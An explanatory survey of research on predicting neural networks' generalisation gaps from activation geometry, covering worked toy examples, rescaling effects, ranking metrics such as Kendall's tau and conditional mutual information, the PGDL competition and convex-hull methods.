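# Predicting generalisation from the shape of a neural network's activations: convex hulls, margin distributions and persistent homology

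## Activations as points in space, and the generalisation gap

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training on examples. For every input, each stage of the chain produces a list of numbers, called activations. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point, so a training set of thousands of examples gives a cloud of thousands of points at each stage. The cloud's shape includes its outer surface, its spread, its clumps and sometimes holes. Since the late 2010s, researchers in a small field have studied whether this shape, measured on training data alone, predicts how well the network will perform on new data.

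Researchers have measured these points in several ways. Some compute the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the points. Others measure margins, the distances from points to the place where the network's answer changes, or the separation and dimension of the clusters that the classes form. Persistent homology, a tool from topology, records the distance thresholds at which connected pieces and holes appear and disappear in the cloud of points. Each method reduces the cloud to a summary, which is a number or a short list of numbers. Most of the tests date from 2018 to 2024 and used pools of small image classifiers. For all of these methods, it is unclear whether the summary adds information or only reflects something far simpler, such as how many layers the network has.

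### A network for judging mangoes

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, adapt a textbook problem: decide whether a mango at the Groningen market is good from its colour $c$ (0 for dark green, 1 for dark brown) and its softness $s$ (0 for rock hard, 1 for mushy). A very small network can do this. Its middle layer has three neurons. Each one takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. That cut-off at zero is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. With weights picked by hand to keep the arithmetic easy, the three neurons compute

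$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c+s), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c+s-1.2), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-s).$$

The output layer turns these into two scores, $h_1 - h_3$ for "good" and $3h_2 + 0.5$ for "not good", and the higher score determines the label. Four training mangoes give the following.

| Mango | $c$, $s$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Score "good" | Score "not good" | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
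| A | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | not good |
| B | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | good |
| C | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | good |
| D | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | not good |

Larger networks repeat the same step. In the general form, a layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and passes each resulting number through a function such as the ReLU (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023, *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*).

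A layer's activation space has one coordinate per neuron. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Geometric Structure of Activation Spaces in Neural Networks*, use the term for the space that a layer's output vectors form. The activation space of the mango network's middle layer has three dimensions, and mango B is at (1.0, 0, 0). The decision boundary lies in the same space, and *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) defines it, for a pair of classes, as the set of points where the two scores are equal. Here that is the flat plane $h_1 - h_3 = 3h_2 + 0.5$, with B and C on one side and A and D on the other. In the original square of colour and softness, the same boundary has corners because the ReLU bends it, so a point's distance to the boundary depends on the layer where one measures it.

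### Two clouds from one table

The three middle columns of the table, four mangoes by three neurons, contain two different clouds.

Taking the rows as points gives the input point cloud, which has four points in three dimensions, one per mango. Taking the columns as points gives the neuron point cloud, which has three points in four dimensions, one per neuron. The first neuron, for example, is at (0.3, 1.0, 1.0, 1.8). In realistic cases the two clouds differ greatly. Jia and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 neurons per layer on 50,000 images, so each layer's input point cloud has 50,000 points in 1,024 dimensions, and its neuron point cloud has 1,024 points in 50,000 dimensions.

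Convex hulls, cluster measurements and margins all use the input point cloud, since they concern where the examples of each class lie. The neuron point cloud is used mainly in topological work. In *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020) pass the training set through a network and compute the correlation between every pair of neurons. Strongly correlated neurons count as close together, whether or not they are connected. In the mango table, the first two neurons rise and fall together (correlation 0.84), while the third moves against both. An input point cloud requires choosing a layer, but a neuron point cloud can include neurons from all layers because each neuron has exactly one value per input. Corneanu and colleagues limit the number of nodes by averaging each convolutional filter, a small pattern detector that slides across the image,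 into a single node, and they give 10,000 nodes as a reasonable upper limit.

Persistent homology itself works on either cloud, so "the topology of a network's activations" is ambiguous until one knows what the points are.

### The gap that training data hide

The mango network labels all four training examples correctly, but this is little evidence of how well it will label new mangoes. Sterkenburg and colleagues review a theory about the difference between the error on the training sample and the true risk, which is the probability of a mistake on a new example from the same source. Nobody can compute the true risk directly, so researchers estimate it with a test set of examples that were not used in training. The generalisation gap is then training accuracy minus test accuracy. If the mango network labels 80 of 100 new mangoes correctly, its gap is 20 percentage points.

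A small gap does not mean that a network is good, since one that guesses at random has a gap near zero. One of Jia and colleagues' networks, for handwritten digits, reached 100% accuracy in training and 94.8% on test data, a gap of about 5 points. A network of the same design for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, reached 94.7% and 46.6%, a gap of about 48 points.

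A network's training performance may give no hint of its generalisation gap, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with a random one. A frog might be labelled "truck", and since no rule connects picture to label, a network can only get the training set right by memorising it. They kept the architectures, the training algorithm and its settings the same. The results below come from runs without explicit regularisation, the usual extra measures against memorising.

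| Network | True labels: training / test | Gap | Random labels: training / test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% / 85.75% | 14.25 | 100% / 9.78% | 90.22 |
| Small AlexNet | 100% / 76.07% | 23.93 | 99.82% / 9.86% | 89.96 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 100% / 52.39% | 47.61 | 100% / 10.48% | 89.52 |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 100% / 50.51% | 49.49 | 99.34% / 10.61% | 88.73 |

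The gap of the small Inception network, a convolutional image classifier, rises from 14 points to 90 when the true labels are replaced, although the network and its training recipe stay the same. With true labels, all four networks score 100% in training, but their gaps range from 14 to 49 points. Parameter count does not explain these differences either. The network with three hidden layers has the most parameters and the network with one hidden layer has the fewest, yet their gaps are nearly the same.

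Training loss, the continuous error score that training reduces, is no more informative than training accuracy, because it ends up close to zero in such networks. Jiang and colleagues show three convolutional networks with near-zero training loss on CIFAR-10 and test accuracies of 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%. The network with the lowest test accuracy was trained with 20% of its labels corrupted. Random labels slowed training by a small constant factor, so the loss can fall at slightly different speeds even when it ends up at about the same value.

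Zhang and colleagues found the same result in other settings. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, their network fitted 95.20% of random labels. It still fitted 91.18% with both dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Networks also fitted images of pure random noise, and began fitting them sooner than real photographs with random labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels.

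*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that the experiment shows guarantees computed from the architecture alone are usually too weak, not that deep networks cannot generalise. Such guarantees depend on how many labellings a network could fit, and these networks could apparently fit any.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and argues that generalisation never needed rethinking. He reproduces the noisy-label result with a Gaussian process, a much older kind of statistical model, and points to long-standing bounds that depend on the particular solution training arrived at. One of them limits how far the expected error $E$ of a trained model $h$ can exceed $E_{\text{train}}$, its error on $n$ training examples. The limit fails with a chance of no more than $\delta$:

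$$E - E_{\text{train}} \le \Delta\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\big(\delta\,P(h)\big)}{2n}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the range the error can take, and $P(h)$ is the weight of $h$ under a prior fixed before training. A model that compresses to a small file can have a large $P(h)$ and so a tight bound, even if its architecture could express many other functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues are less satisfied with this type of explanation, because how simple an individual model looks depends on the encoding, and they know of no theorem that robustly ties such simplicity to generalisation.

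For prediction, the two positions are closer than they sound. If the same network can have a generalisation gap of 14 points or 90, the explanation has to be in the trained network and its data, and activations are one place to look. But a summary of activations is also a property of an individual model, often with no bound behind it, so the case for using it has to rest on experiments. A bound gives only an upper limit on the gap, and Jiang and colleagues concede, when comparing their measure with theoretical bounds, that the bounds were never meant as close estimates.

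### Why not simply hold data out?

The usual solution is to test the network on held-out data, which works well. If a network's true accuracy is 85%, a test on 1,000 fresh examples measures it with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, and 10,000 examples reduce that to about 0.4. The method uses no geometry and assumes only that the held-out examples come from the same source as the future ones.

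Some arguments for predicting generalisation without held-out data are stronger than others. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) lists four uses for a good predictor: understanding why networks generalise, choosing between models, adding the measure to the training objective, and judging a network when there is too little data to set any aside. The last is the most practical, because with only 100 held-out examples the standard error given above grows to about 3.6 points, and those examples can't be used for training.

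Corneanu and colleagues also raise the problem of reused test sets. Researchers who can see their test results keep changing the network until the results improve, and after enough rounds the network suits that particular test set and its score overstates how well it generalises. A third party can keep a test set secret, but then developers get results only once every several months, and somebody has to pay for the upkeep. Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set*, seek to do without the validation set, the data that developers usually set aside to monitor training. They compare the topology of a network at consecutive moments of training and report that the amount of change correlates with accuracy on held-out data.

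These methods need no test data for the network being judged, but they do need it for the networks used to fit the predictor. Jiang and colleagues fit their predictor on a pool of networks whose gaps they already know, and Corneanu and colleagues likewise fit a linear formula that turns topological summaries into a gap. Whether a formula fitted on one pool carries over to another is a question of how to score predictors. Another motive for studying these summaries is to understand generalisation, and a summary could help with that even if it were useless as a replacement for testing. A measurement that reliably increased with the gap would be a clue to what memorising looks like inside a network, even if 1,000 held-out images gave a better estimate of the gap.

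### Ten times larger and exactly the same

All of these methods measure distances between activations in some way, but rescaling a network's weights can change those distances without changing its outputs. Suppose we multiply every weight and bias in the middle layer of the mango network by 10. The first neuron now computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(10c+10s)$, the second computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(10c+10s-12)$, and all hidden activations become ten times larger. If we then divide the output layer's weights by 10 and leave its bias unchanged, the scores become $0.1h_1 - 0.1h_3$ and $0.3h_2 + 0.5$, which equal the old scores for every possible mango. Training accuracy, test accuracy and the generalisation gap therefore stay the same.

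In activation space, mangoes B and D have moved from (1.0, 0, 0) and (1.8, 0.6, 0), a distance of 1 apart, to (10, 0, 0) and (18, 6, 0), a distance of 10 apart. The distance from B to the decision boundary has grown from 0.15 to 1.5. Although the two networks compute the same function, anyone who took a large distance from the boundary as a sign of good generalisation would rate the second far above the first.

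The trick works because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $\alpha$, so a factor introduced in one layer can be cancelled in the next. The same rescaling had already weakened the case for an earlier candidate for predicting generalisation, the flatness of the training loss. Many researchers suspected that networks generalise well when this loss barely rises as the weights change slightly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that rescaling can make the loss around a trained network arbitrarily sharp, by common definitions of sharpness, without changing the network's predictions. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) studies whether removing this freedom to rescale can tighten provable generalisation bounds.

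The task does not fix the scale of a layer, and training does not standardise it, so scale matters even though nobody multiplies layers by 10 in practice. *Path-SGD* (2015) shows that ordinary gradient descent treats rescaled copies of a network differently, so two networks that compute the same function can compute very different ones after a single update. Jiang and colleagues also report that distances to the boundary in hidden layers could not capture the generalisation gap without proper normalisation, which they did by dividing by the overall spread of the layer's activations. A raw distance in activation space therefore means little unless it is measured relative to the scale of the same layer in the same network.

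Using a single yardstick per layer does not remove all of the freedom to rescale, because the factor can differ from neuron to neuron. If we multiply only the second mango neuron by 10 and compensate in the output layer, B is still 0.71 from A, but its distance to D grows from 1 to about 6. The cloud has changed its proportions as well as its size, so no common divisor can restore the original distances. A point inside a convex hull stays inside when an axis is stretched, although distances to the hull change. Correlations between neurons also stay the same, since a correlation already divides by each neuron's spread. The first two mango neurons correlate at 0.84 before and after.

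## How a predictor of generalisation is tested

To test whether a summary predicts generalisation, researchers train a pool of networks on one task while varying the training settings (hyperparameters), such as depth, learning rate and batch size (the number of examples the network processes between weight updates). For each network, they compute the summary from the training data alone, then measure the gap using test data. They then compare the summaries with the gaps across the pool.

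The choice of pool matters as much as the score. If some networks stopped training early, training loss alone would predict much of the difference in generalisation between networks. Most large pools therefore contain networks trained to about the same loss or accuracy.

### Four networks and four scores

Suppose the pool has only four networks, two shallow and two deep. At each depth, one network was trained with small batches and the other with large ones.

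| Network | Depth | Batches | Gap (points) | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | shallow | small | 10 | 2 |
| X | shallow | large | 12 | 1 |
| Y | deep | small | 20 | 4 |
| Z | deep | large | 22 | 3 |

The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, rewards getting the size of the gap right. A formula first turns the summary into a predicted gap $\hat g_i$ for each network, and the score compares the squared errors with those of always guessing the average gap $\bar g$:

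$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat g_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2}$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions worse than the constant guess score below 0. Here the best straight line is $\hat g = 7 + 3.6 \times \text{summary}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.62. This overstates how well the line predicts, because it was fitted to the same four networks, so careful studies compute $R^2$ on networks left out of the fit. That does not fix a more basic problem, which is that depth alone predicts better than the summary here. Guessing 11 points for every shallow network and 21 for every deep one, without using the activations, gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 and would probably do about as well on held-out networks of the same two depths.

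Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, ignores size and rewards correct order. For each pair of networks, one checks whether the network with the larger summary also has the larger gap:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four of the six pairs agree, so $\tau = (4-2)/6 = +0.33$. The two pairs that disagree, W with X and Y with Z, are the only pairs of equal depth, so within each depth the summary ranks the networks backwards ($\tau = -1$). Its modest overall success comes entirely from its correlation with depth.

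Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, proposed a granulated version of Kendall's correlation to expose such cases. It computes $\tau$ only among networks that differ in a single setting, averages the results for each setting, and then averages over settings to give a score called $\Psi$. In the example, both pairs that differ only in depth agree, giving +1, and both pairs that differ only in batch size disagree, giving −1, so $\Psi$ is 0. In the paper's pool of networks, a measure that tracked depth perfectly and ordered networks of equal depth at random would get a $\tau$ of 0.362 but a $\Psi$ of only 0.11.

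Conditional mutual information (CMI) goes further in the same direction. For any pair of networks, let $V_\mu$ record which one has the larger summary and $V_g$ which one has the larger gap. The mutual information $I$ is the amount by which learning $V_\mu$ reduces the uncertainty about $V_g$, and the entropy $H$ is how much uncertainty there was to begin with. One computes the ratio within groups of networks that share certain settings $O$, and keeps the lowest value over the possible choices of $O$, including no settings at all:

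$$\mathrm{CMI} = \min_{O} \frac{I(V_\mu; V_g \mid O)}{H(V_g \mid O)}$$

A summary that tracked only depth would score 0, because it adds no information once depth is known. In the four-network example, agreement in four pairs out of six gives 0.08 with nothing fixed. With depth fixed, the ratio is 1, the maximum, because a ranking that is always backwards is as informative as one that is always right. The minimum is 0.08. A summary that ranked every pair in a pool backwards would get a perfect CMI, so it helps to check the sign of Kendall's correlation too.

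There is also a limit to how many settings can be held fixed, because fixing all of them leaves one network in each group and nothing to compare. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues fix at most two settings at a time, so a summary's score could still be due to a combination of three.

### Failures that an average hides

*Fantastic Generalization Measures* was the first large study of this kind. Its main pool contains $3^7 = 2{,}187$ convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each. Repeats and networks trained on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) bring the total above 10,000. Training stopped when the loss reached 0.01. The study compared about 40 measures, most of them computed from the weights. The table lists some of them, with CMI multiplied by 100.

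| Measure | $\tau$, only dropout varies | $\tau$, only depth varies | Overall $\tau$ | $\Psi$ | CMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0 | −0.909 | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.0 |
| Spectral bound | −0.762 | −0.908 | −0.537 | −0.434 | 3.6 |
| Inverse output margin | −0.593 | 0.758 | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.5 |
| Path norm | 0.270 | 0.934 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.148 | 0.824 | 0.484 | 0.516 | 5.4 |
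| True gap plus noise | 0.657 | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.487 | 16.4 |

The spectral bound depends on how strongly each layer can stretch its input. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path through the network and adds up the products. Sharpness depends on how small a change to the weights can spoil the training accuracy. For comparison, the last row ranks the networks by their true gaps after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Even this ranking gets a CMI of only 16.4 in a pool where many gaps are close together, so a CMI that looks low out of 100 can still be respectable.

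Sharpness did best among the real measures. The spectral bound ranked the networks backwards for every setting but had the second-highest CMI of the real measures in the table, as expected of a score that doesn't depend on the direction of the relationship.

For activation geometry, the most relevant row is for the output margin, the difference between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. The inverse of this margin has a weak positive $\Psi$ of 0.121 overall, but the relation is strong and positive when depth varies and strong and negative when dropout varies. Using it to choose a dropout rate would therefore usually lead to a bad choice.

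Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, focus on this kind of failure. If a measure is right for nine kinds of change and always wrong for a tenth, its average error is 10%, but the average does not show that all the errors come from one kind of change. The researchers argue that a theory of generalisation is only as good as its weakest prediction, so they score each measure by its worst case.

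They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size, using ten random seeds for each. An "environment" is a pair of combinations that differ in one setting, for example three blocks of layers against four. Ten seeds per combination give 100 pairs of networks, and the sign-error is the share of those pairs in which the measure wrongly predicts which network has the larger generalisation gap. They gave less weight to pairs with similar gaps and dropped those where the difference could easily be noise from the finite test set. Across 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures had at least one environment in which it was wrong every time.

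How well the measures worked depended on what was changed. Most handled changes in training-set size well, though a few that multiply the norms of the layers' weights sometimes grew with more data while the generalisation gap shrank. Nearly all of them failed when depth changed. One of the better measures, based on flatness, worked when depth went from three blocks to four but failed completely from four to five. Performance across changes in width was hard to judge because only 328 of 4,000 environments had differences larger than the noise.

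Judging a measure by its worst case is harsh, because one bad environment among very many is enough for it to fail. This standard suits a scientific theory better than a tool for choosing models, which would be useful if it were right nine times out of ten. Dziugaite and colleagues also ran a second test, in which they predicted the size of the generalisation gap with a single formula for all 1,000 combinations. Many measures beat a constant guess on this test, so they carry some information. The 24 measures include almost nothing about activations apart from the output margin, so the study is more a warning about how to score convex hulls or persistent homology than evidence against them.

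The two studies also disagree in places. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that did much better than chance on average when depth changed, while the earlier study had found several. This may be partly because most of the networks in the earlier pool used dropout and none in the later pool did. A measure that scores well on one pool of networks may therefore not score well on another.

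A later paper, *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021), compares measures that can be computed for a single layer, as most summaries of activations can, and provides another collection of trained networks, GenProb. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile. Its comparisons include DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, image classifiers with connections that skip layers, a design that both earlier studies left out.

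### PGDL: one public test for everyone

Training thousands of networks takes a lot of computation, and results from private pools of networks are hard to compare. The competition Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL), held at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, addressed both problems. Teams submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). The organisers ran the code on networks that the teams could not see.

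There are eight tasks, numbered 1 to 9 because Task 3 was never released. Mouton gives the number of networks in each and the range of their test accuracies.

| Task | Stage | Architecture | Images | Networks | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | public | VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 96 | 66.8–86.3 |
| 2 | public | Network in Network | SVHN | 54 | 70.3–95.1 |
| 4 | leaderboard | fully convolutional, with batch normalisation | CINIC-10 | 96 | 53.9–67.9 |
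| 5 | leaderboard | fully convolutional, without it | CINIC-10 | 64 | 25.3–66.7 |
| 6 | final | Network in Network | Oxford Flowers | 96 | 58.4–73.9 |
| 7 | final | Network in Network | Oxford Pets | 48 | 44.8–51.8 |
| 8 | final | VGG-like | Fashion-MNIST | 64 | 90.4–93.6 |
| 9 | final | Network in Network | CIFAR-10, augmented | 32 | 84.4–93.1 |

All three architectures are convolutional. VGG-like networks stack convolutional layers and end in one or more fully connected layers. A Network in Network places one-pixel filters between its larger filters and usually averages over the image at the end. Batch normalisation rescales activations during training. Within each task, the organisers varied settings such as dropout, weight decay, batch size and the number of layers or filters.

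Teams could download Tasks 1 and 2 to develop their methods. The organisers kept Tasks 4 and 5 on their server and used them to score the daily leaderboard. Only Tasks 6 to 9 decided the winner. Later papers usually call Tasks 1, 2, 4 and 5 the development set. The split guards against methods that work on only one collection of networks, since the final tasks involve new datasets as well as new networks.

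All 550 networks classify at least 99% of their training images correctly. Training accuracy is therefore almost useless for predicting generalisation, and ranking networks by generalisation gap is practically the same as ranking them by test accuracy. The official score is conditional mutual information (CMI), averaged over tasks and usually multiplied by 100.

The design of PGDL limits what its scores can show. Scores are averaged over tasks, so a summary with 50 on one task and 0 on another gets the same average as one with 25 on both, which is the problem Dziugaite and colleagues raised. The tasks also differ in difficulty. In Task 8, the test accuracies of 64 networks fall within a range of about 3 points, and an accuracy of 92% measured on Fashion-MNIST's 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Testing all the networks on the same images cancels some of that noise,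 but the order of networks with similar accuracies still depends partly on chance. During the leaderboard stage, code also had to process a network in about five minutes on average, which disadvantages summaries that are slow to compute.

### Rivals that do not need the shape

A summary of activation geometry has to be compared with simpler methods, some of which do very well on PGDL. Those that do well alter the training images or generate similar ones, then count how often the network is still right.

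The Always Generalize team, which came second, altered the training images. According to Mouton, the team flipped and cropped them, changed their colours, and applied filters that pick out edges, because it believed that convolutional networks rely heavily on texture. The method penalised networks more for errors on changes that leave texture intact, such as flips and crops. It averaged 38.98 on the development tasks but only 10.16 on the final ones.

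The scores for individual tasks suggest why. The method scored 52.59 on Task 1 and 11.30 on Task 9, although both tasks use CIFAR-10. The networks in Task 9 had trained on flipped and cropped images, so doing well on such images reflected only how they had been trained. The networks in Tasks 6 and 7 also trained on altered images.

In *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) replaced the test set with images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce new images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They trained a GAN on each task's training images, had it generate labelled images, and used the difference between training accuracy and accuracy on the generated images as the predicted gap. Without tuning any settings for the purpose, they got the following CMI scores.

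| Task | Altered training images | GAN images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.59 | 62.62 |
| 2 | 20.62 | 34.72 |
| 4 | 57.81 | 52.80 |
| 5 | 24.89 | 53.56 |
| 8 | 13.79 | 30.25 |
| 9 | 11.30 | 33.51 |

The GAN method does best on five of the six tasks, and its development average is 50.93. This is surprising because GANs are known to miss much of the variety in their training data. Part of the explanation may lie in activation space. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues measured distances between sets of activations, class by class, in image classifiers with over 97% training accuracy. The activations for generated images were closer to those for test images than the activations for training images were, even though the GAN was not trained on any test images.

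Tasks 6 and 7, which use Oxford Flowers and Oxford Pets, are missing because standard GAN training did not work on them without a lot of adjustment. Oxford Flowers has only 2,040 training images for 102 kinds of flower, and Oxford Pets has 3,680 for 37 breeds. Leaving out these small datasets is a serious gap in the evidence, since a shortage of data is the most practical reason for wanting to predict generalisation without a test set. Mouton also doubts that the method should count as a complexity measure, because it does not connect generalisation to any property of the network. A practical predictor doesn't need that connection, but without it the method is little help in explaining why one network generalises better than another.

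The third rival method varies the strength of the alteration. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (Schiff, Quanz and colleagues, 2021) blends each training image $x$ with another image $x'$ to get $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha x'$, and plots the network's accuracy as $\alpha$ rises from 0 towards 0.5. Two scores, adapted from measures of income inequality, each reduce this curve to one number. The Gi-score, named after the Gini coefficient, adds up the accuracy as $\alpha$ grows and measures how far the total falls short of that of an ideal network, which classifies every blend correctly. The Pal-score compares accuracy on the strongest 60% of blends with accuracy on the weakest 10%.

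Two networks can have the same accuracy at $\alpha = 0.5$ but differ at smaller values, which is why the whole curve is used. Each score on its own varies a lot from task to task. The Gi-score for blends of images from different classes gets 3.03 on the VGG-like CIFAR-10 networks and 34.34 on the Network in Network ones. Combining the Gi-score with accuracy on blended images gives steadier results. Mouton reports averages for this combination of 23.05 on the development tasks and 24.18 on the final ones, slightly above the 22.92 of the winning team, Interpex. Interpex's entry multiplied a measure of cluster separation by a score based on blended images.

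Schiff and colleagues also blend the activations of the first layer instead of the images. This tests how far the network's answer stays correct along the straight line between two points in that layer's activation space. If both points belong to the same class, the line lies inside the convex hull of that class's activations at that layer.

All of these averages should be read with some caution. The competition rules allowed one final submission, but Mouton reports that each team had three tries on the final tasks, and that Always Generalize used them to test different settings of its method. The networks were made public afterwards, and he notes that the later papers, including those on GANs and response curves, don't report results on the development and final tasks separately or say that either set was held out while the methods were being designed. Interpex used each of its tries for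 a different measure, and Mouton considers its three scores the only truly reliable ones.

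## Convex hulls of activations

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. In the plane, the convex hull of a cloud of points is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. In any number of dimensions, the hull consists of all weighted averages of the points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. An extreme point is a point of the cloud that is not a weighted average of the others. Deleting an extreme point shrinks the hull, while deleting any other point leaves it unchanged.

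Studies of activations usually compute one hull per class, from the activations of that class's training examples at one layer. If the hull approximates the region the class occupies well, the distances between hulls, or from new examples to the hulls, might be related to generalisation.

### Measuring the distance to a hull

To find the distance from a point $v$ to the hull of a set $\mathcal{S}$ of points $x_1, \dots, x_S$, one looks for the weighted average that comes closest to $v$:

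$$d(v, \mathcal{S}) = \min_{\alpha} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{S} \alpha_i x_i \Big\| \quad \text{with } \alpha_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Minimising the squared distance gives the same weights and makes this a quadratic programme (minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints), which standard software solves reliably. The distance is 0 exactly when $v$ lies in the hull. Suppose class A has points at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and $v$ is (3, 1). The weights that minimise the distance are one half each, so the closest point of the hull is (0, 1), at a distance of 3. Both class A points are farther away, at about 3.16.

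The programme has one unknown weight per point, however many dimensions there are. Describing the hull's surface is much harder, because the number of flat faces can grow exponentially with the dimension. If we put two points on each axis, one on either side of the origin, the hull has 4 sides in the plane, 8 faces in three dimensions and $2^d$ faces in $d$ dimensions. For a layer of 1,024 neurons, this takes 2,048 points, and the number of faces has 309 digits.

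Jia and colleagues therefore store points instead of faces. They look for a subset $E$ of the class whose hull comes within a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$ of every point in the class, and they build it greedily:

1. Choose a starting set $E$ with a fast but rough method based on matrix factorisation, which also picks some interior points.
2. Compute the distance from every point in the class to the hull of $E$, and stop if the largest distance is at most $\epsilon$.
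3. Otherwise, consider each point still outside the hull. Work out how far the worst-placed point would be from the hull if $E$ included this candidate, and add the candidate that makes this worst distance smallest.
4. Delete from $E$ any point that lies in the hull of the others, drop the outside points that the larger hull now covers, and return to step 2.

Step 3 is slow when most points are still outside, because its running time grows with the square of their number. The rough start avoids most of that work. On one two-dimensional toy dataset, the purely greedy method took 2,075 seconds, the rough method took 8 seconds, and the combination took 9 seconds.

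### Disjoint hulls and the largest margin

Two classes are linearly separable if some flat plane has all of one class strictly on one side and all of the other class strictly on the other. This is possible exactly when their hulls are disjoint, and the largest margin that any plane can achieve is half the distance between the hulls:

$$\text{largest margin} = \tfrac{1}{2} \min \big\{ \|p - q\| : p \in \mathrm{hull}(A),\ q \in \mathrm{hull}(B) \big\}$$

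If a plane separates the two classes, their hulls cannot meet, because a weighted average of points on one side of the plane stays on that side. Conversely, suppose the hulls are disjoint, and let $p$ in the hull of class A and $q$ in the hull of class B be as close together as possible. Consider the plane halfway between $p$ and $q$, at right angles to the line joining them. If some point $a$ of class A were closer to this plane than $p$, or beyond it, we could move slightly from $p$ towards $a$, stay inside the hull and get closer to $q$, which contradicts the choice of $p$ and $q$. The same argument works for class B, so every point is at least $\tfrac12\|p-q\|$ from the plane. No separating plane has a larger margin, because a plane with margin $m$ also has $p$ and $q$ at least $m$ away on opposite sides, which requires $\|p-q\| \ge 2m$.

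Suppose class A has points at (0, 0) and (0, 2), as before, and class B has points at (3, 1) and (5, 1). Each hull is a line segment, vertical for A and horizontal for B. Their closest points are (0, 1) and (3, 1), so the hull distance is 3. The boundary with the largest margin is the vertical line x = 1.5, with a margin of 1.5 on each side.

A network may not use the best plane. In the mango network's hidden layer, the hulls of the good and not-good mangoes are about 0.26 apart, which would allow a margin of 0.13, but the output layer's plane has a margin of only 0.09. Half the hull distance is an upper limit on the network's margin in its last hidden layer. In earlier layers the network's boundary bends, so margins there require an approximation.

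If a network classifies all its training examples correctly, the convex hulls of the classes in its last hidden layer must be disjoint, because the output layer separates every pair of classes with a plane. This also holds for a network that has memorised random labels. Among networks that fit their training data perfectly, disjointness at that layer therefore can't help predict the generalisation gap. Only the distance between the hulls could help, and like any distance in activation space, it needs normalising. Manifold capacity, which comes from the study of class clusters, measures how many classes a layer can separate in this way.

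### Four networks and their hulls

Jia and colleagues applied these tools to four fully connected networks, each with four layers of 1,024 neurons. Two are the image classifiers mentioned earlier, for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The other two classified entries from a large graph of academic publications, after the researchers had converted each entry into a list of 64 numbers. One of these datasets, FOS-CS-5, has five fields of computer science as its classes, and the other, GOOGLE-8, has eight categories of publication venue.

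In every layer of all four networks, every activation vector was an extreme point of its class. Jia and colleagues suggest that the networks may learn something different from every input. They also found no vector, from training or test data, inside the hull of another class.

The hulls can still intersect despite this second finding. For example, the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2) crosses the segment from (0, 2) to (2, 0), although neither contains an endpoint of the other. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this, but they consider it computationally infeasible to test whether the hulls are separate. Computing the volume of an intersection is indeed very hard in high dimensions, but a linear programme can determine whether one exists by searching for a weighted average of one class that equals a weighted average of the other. For two CIFAR-10 classes of 5,000 training images each, the programme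 has 10,000 unknowns and 1,026 equations, which ordinary solvers can handle.

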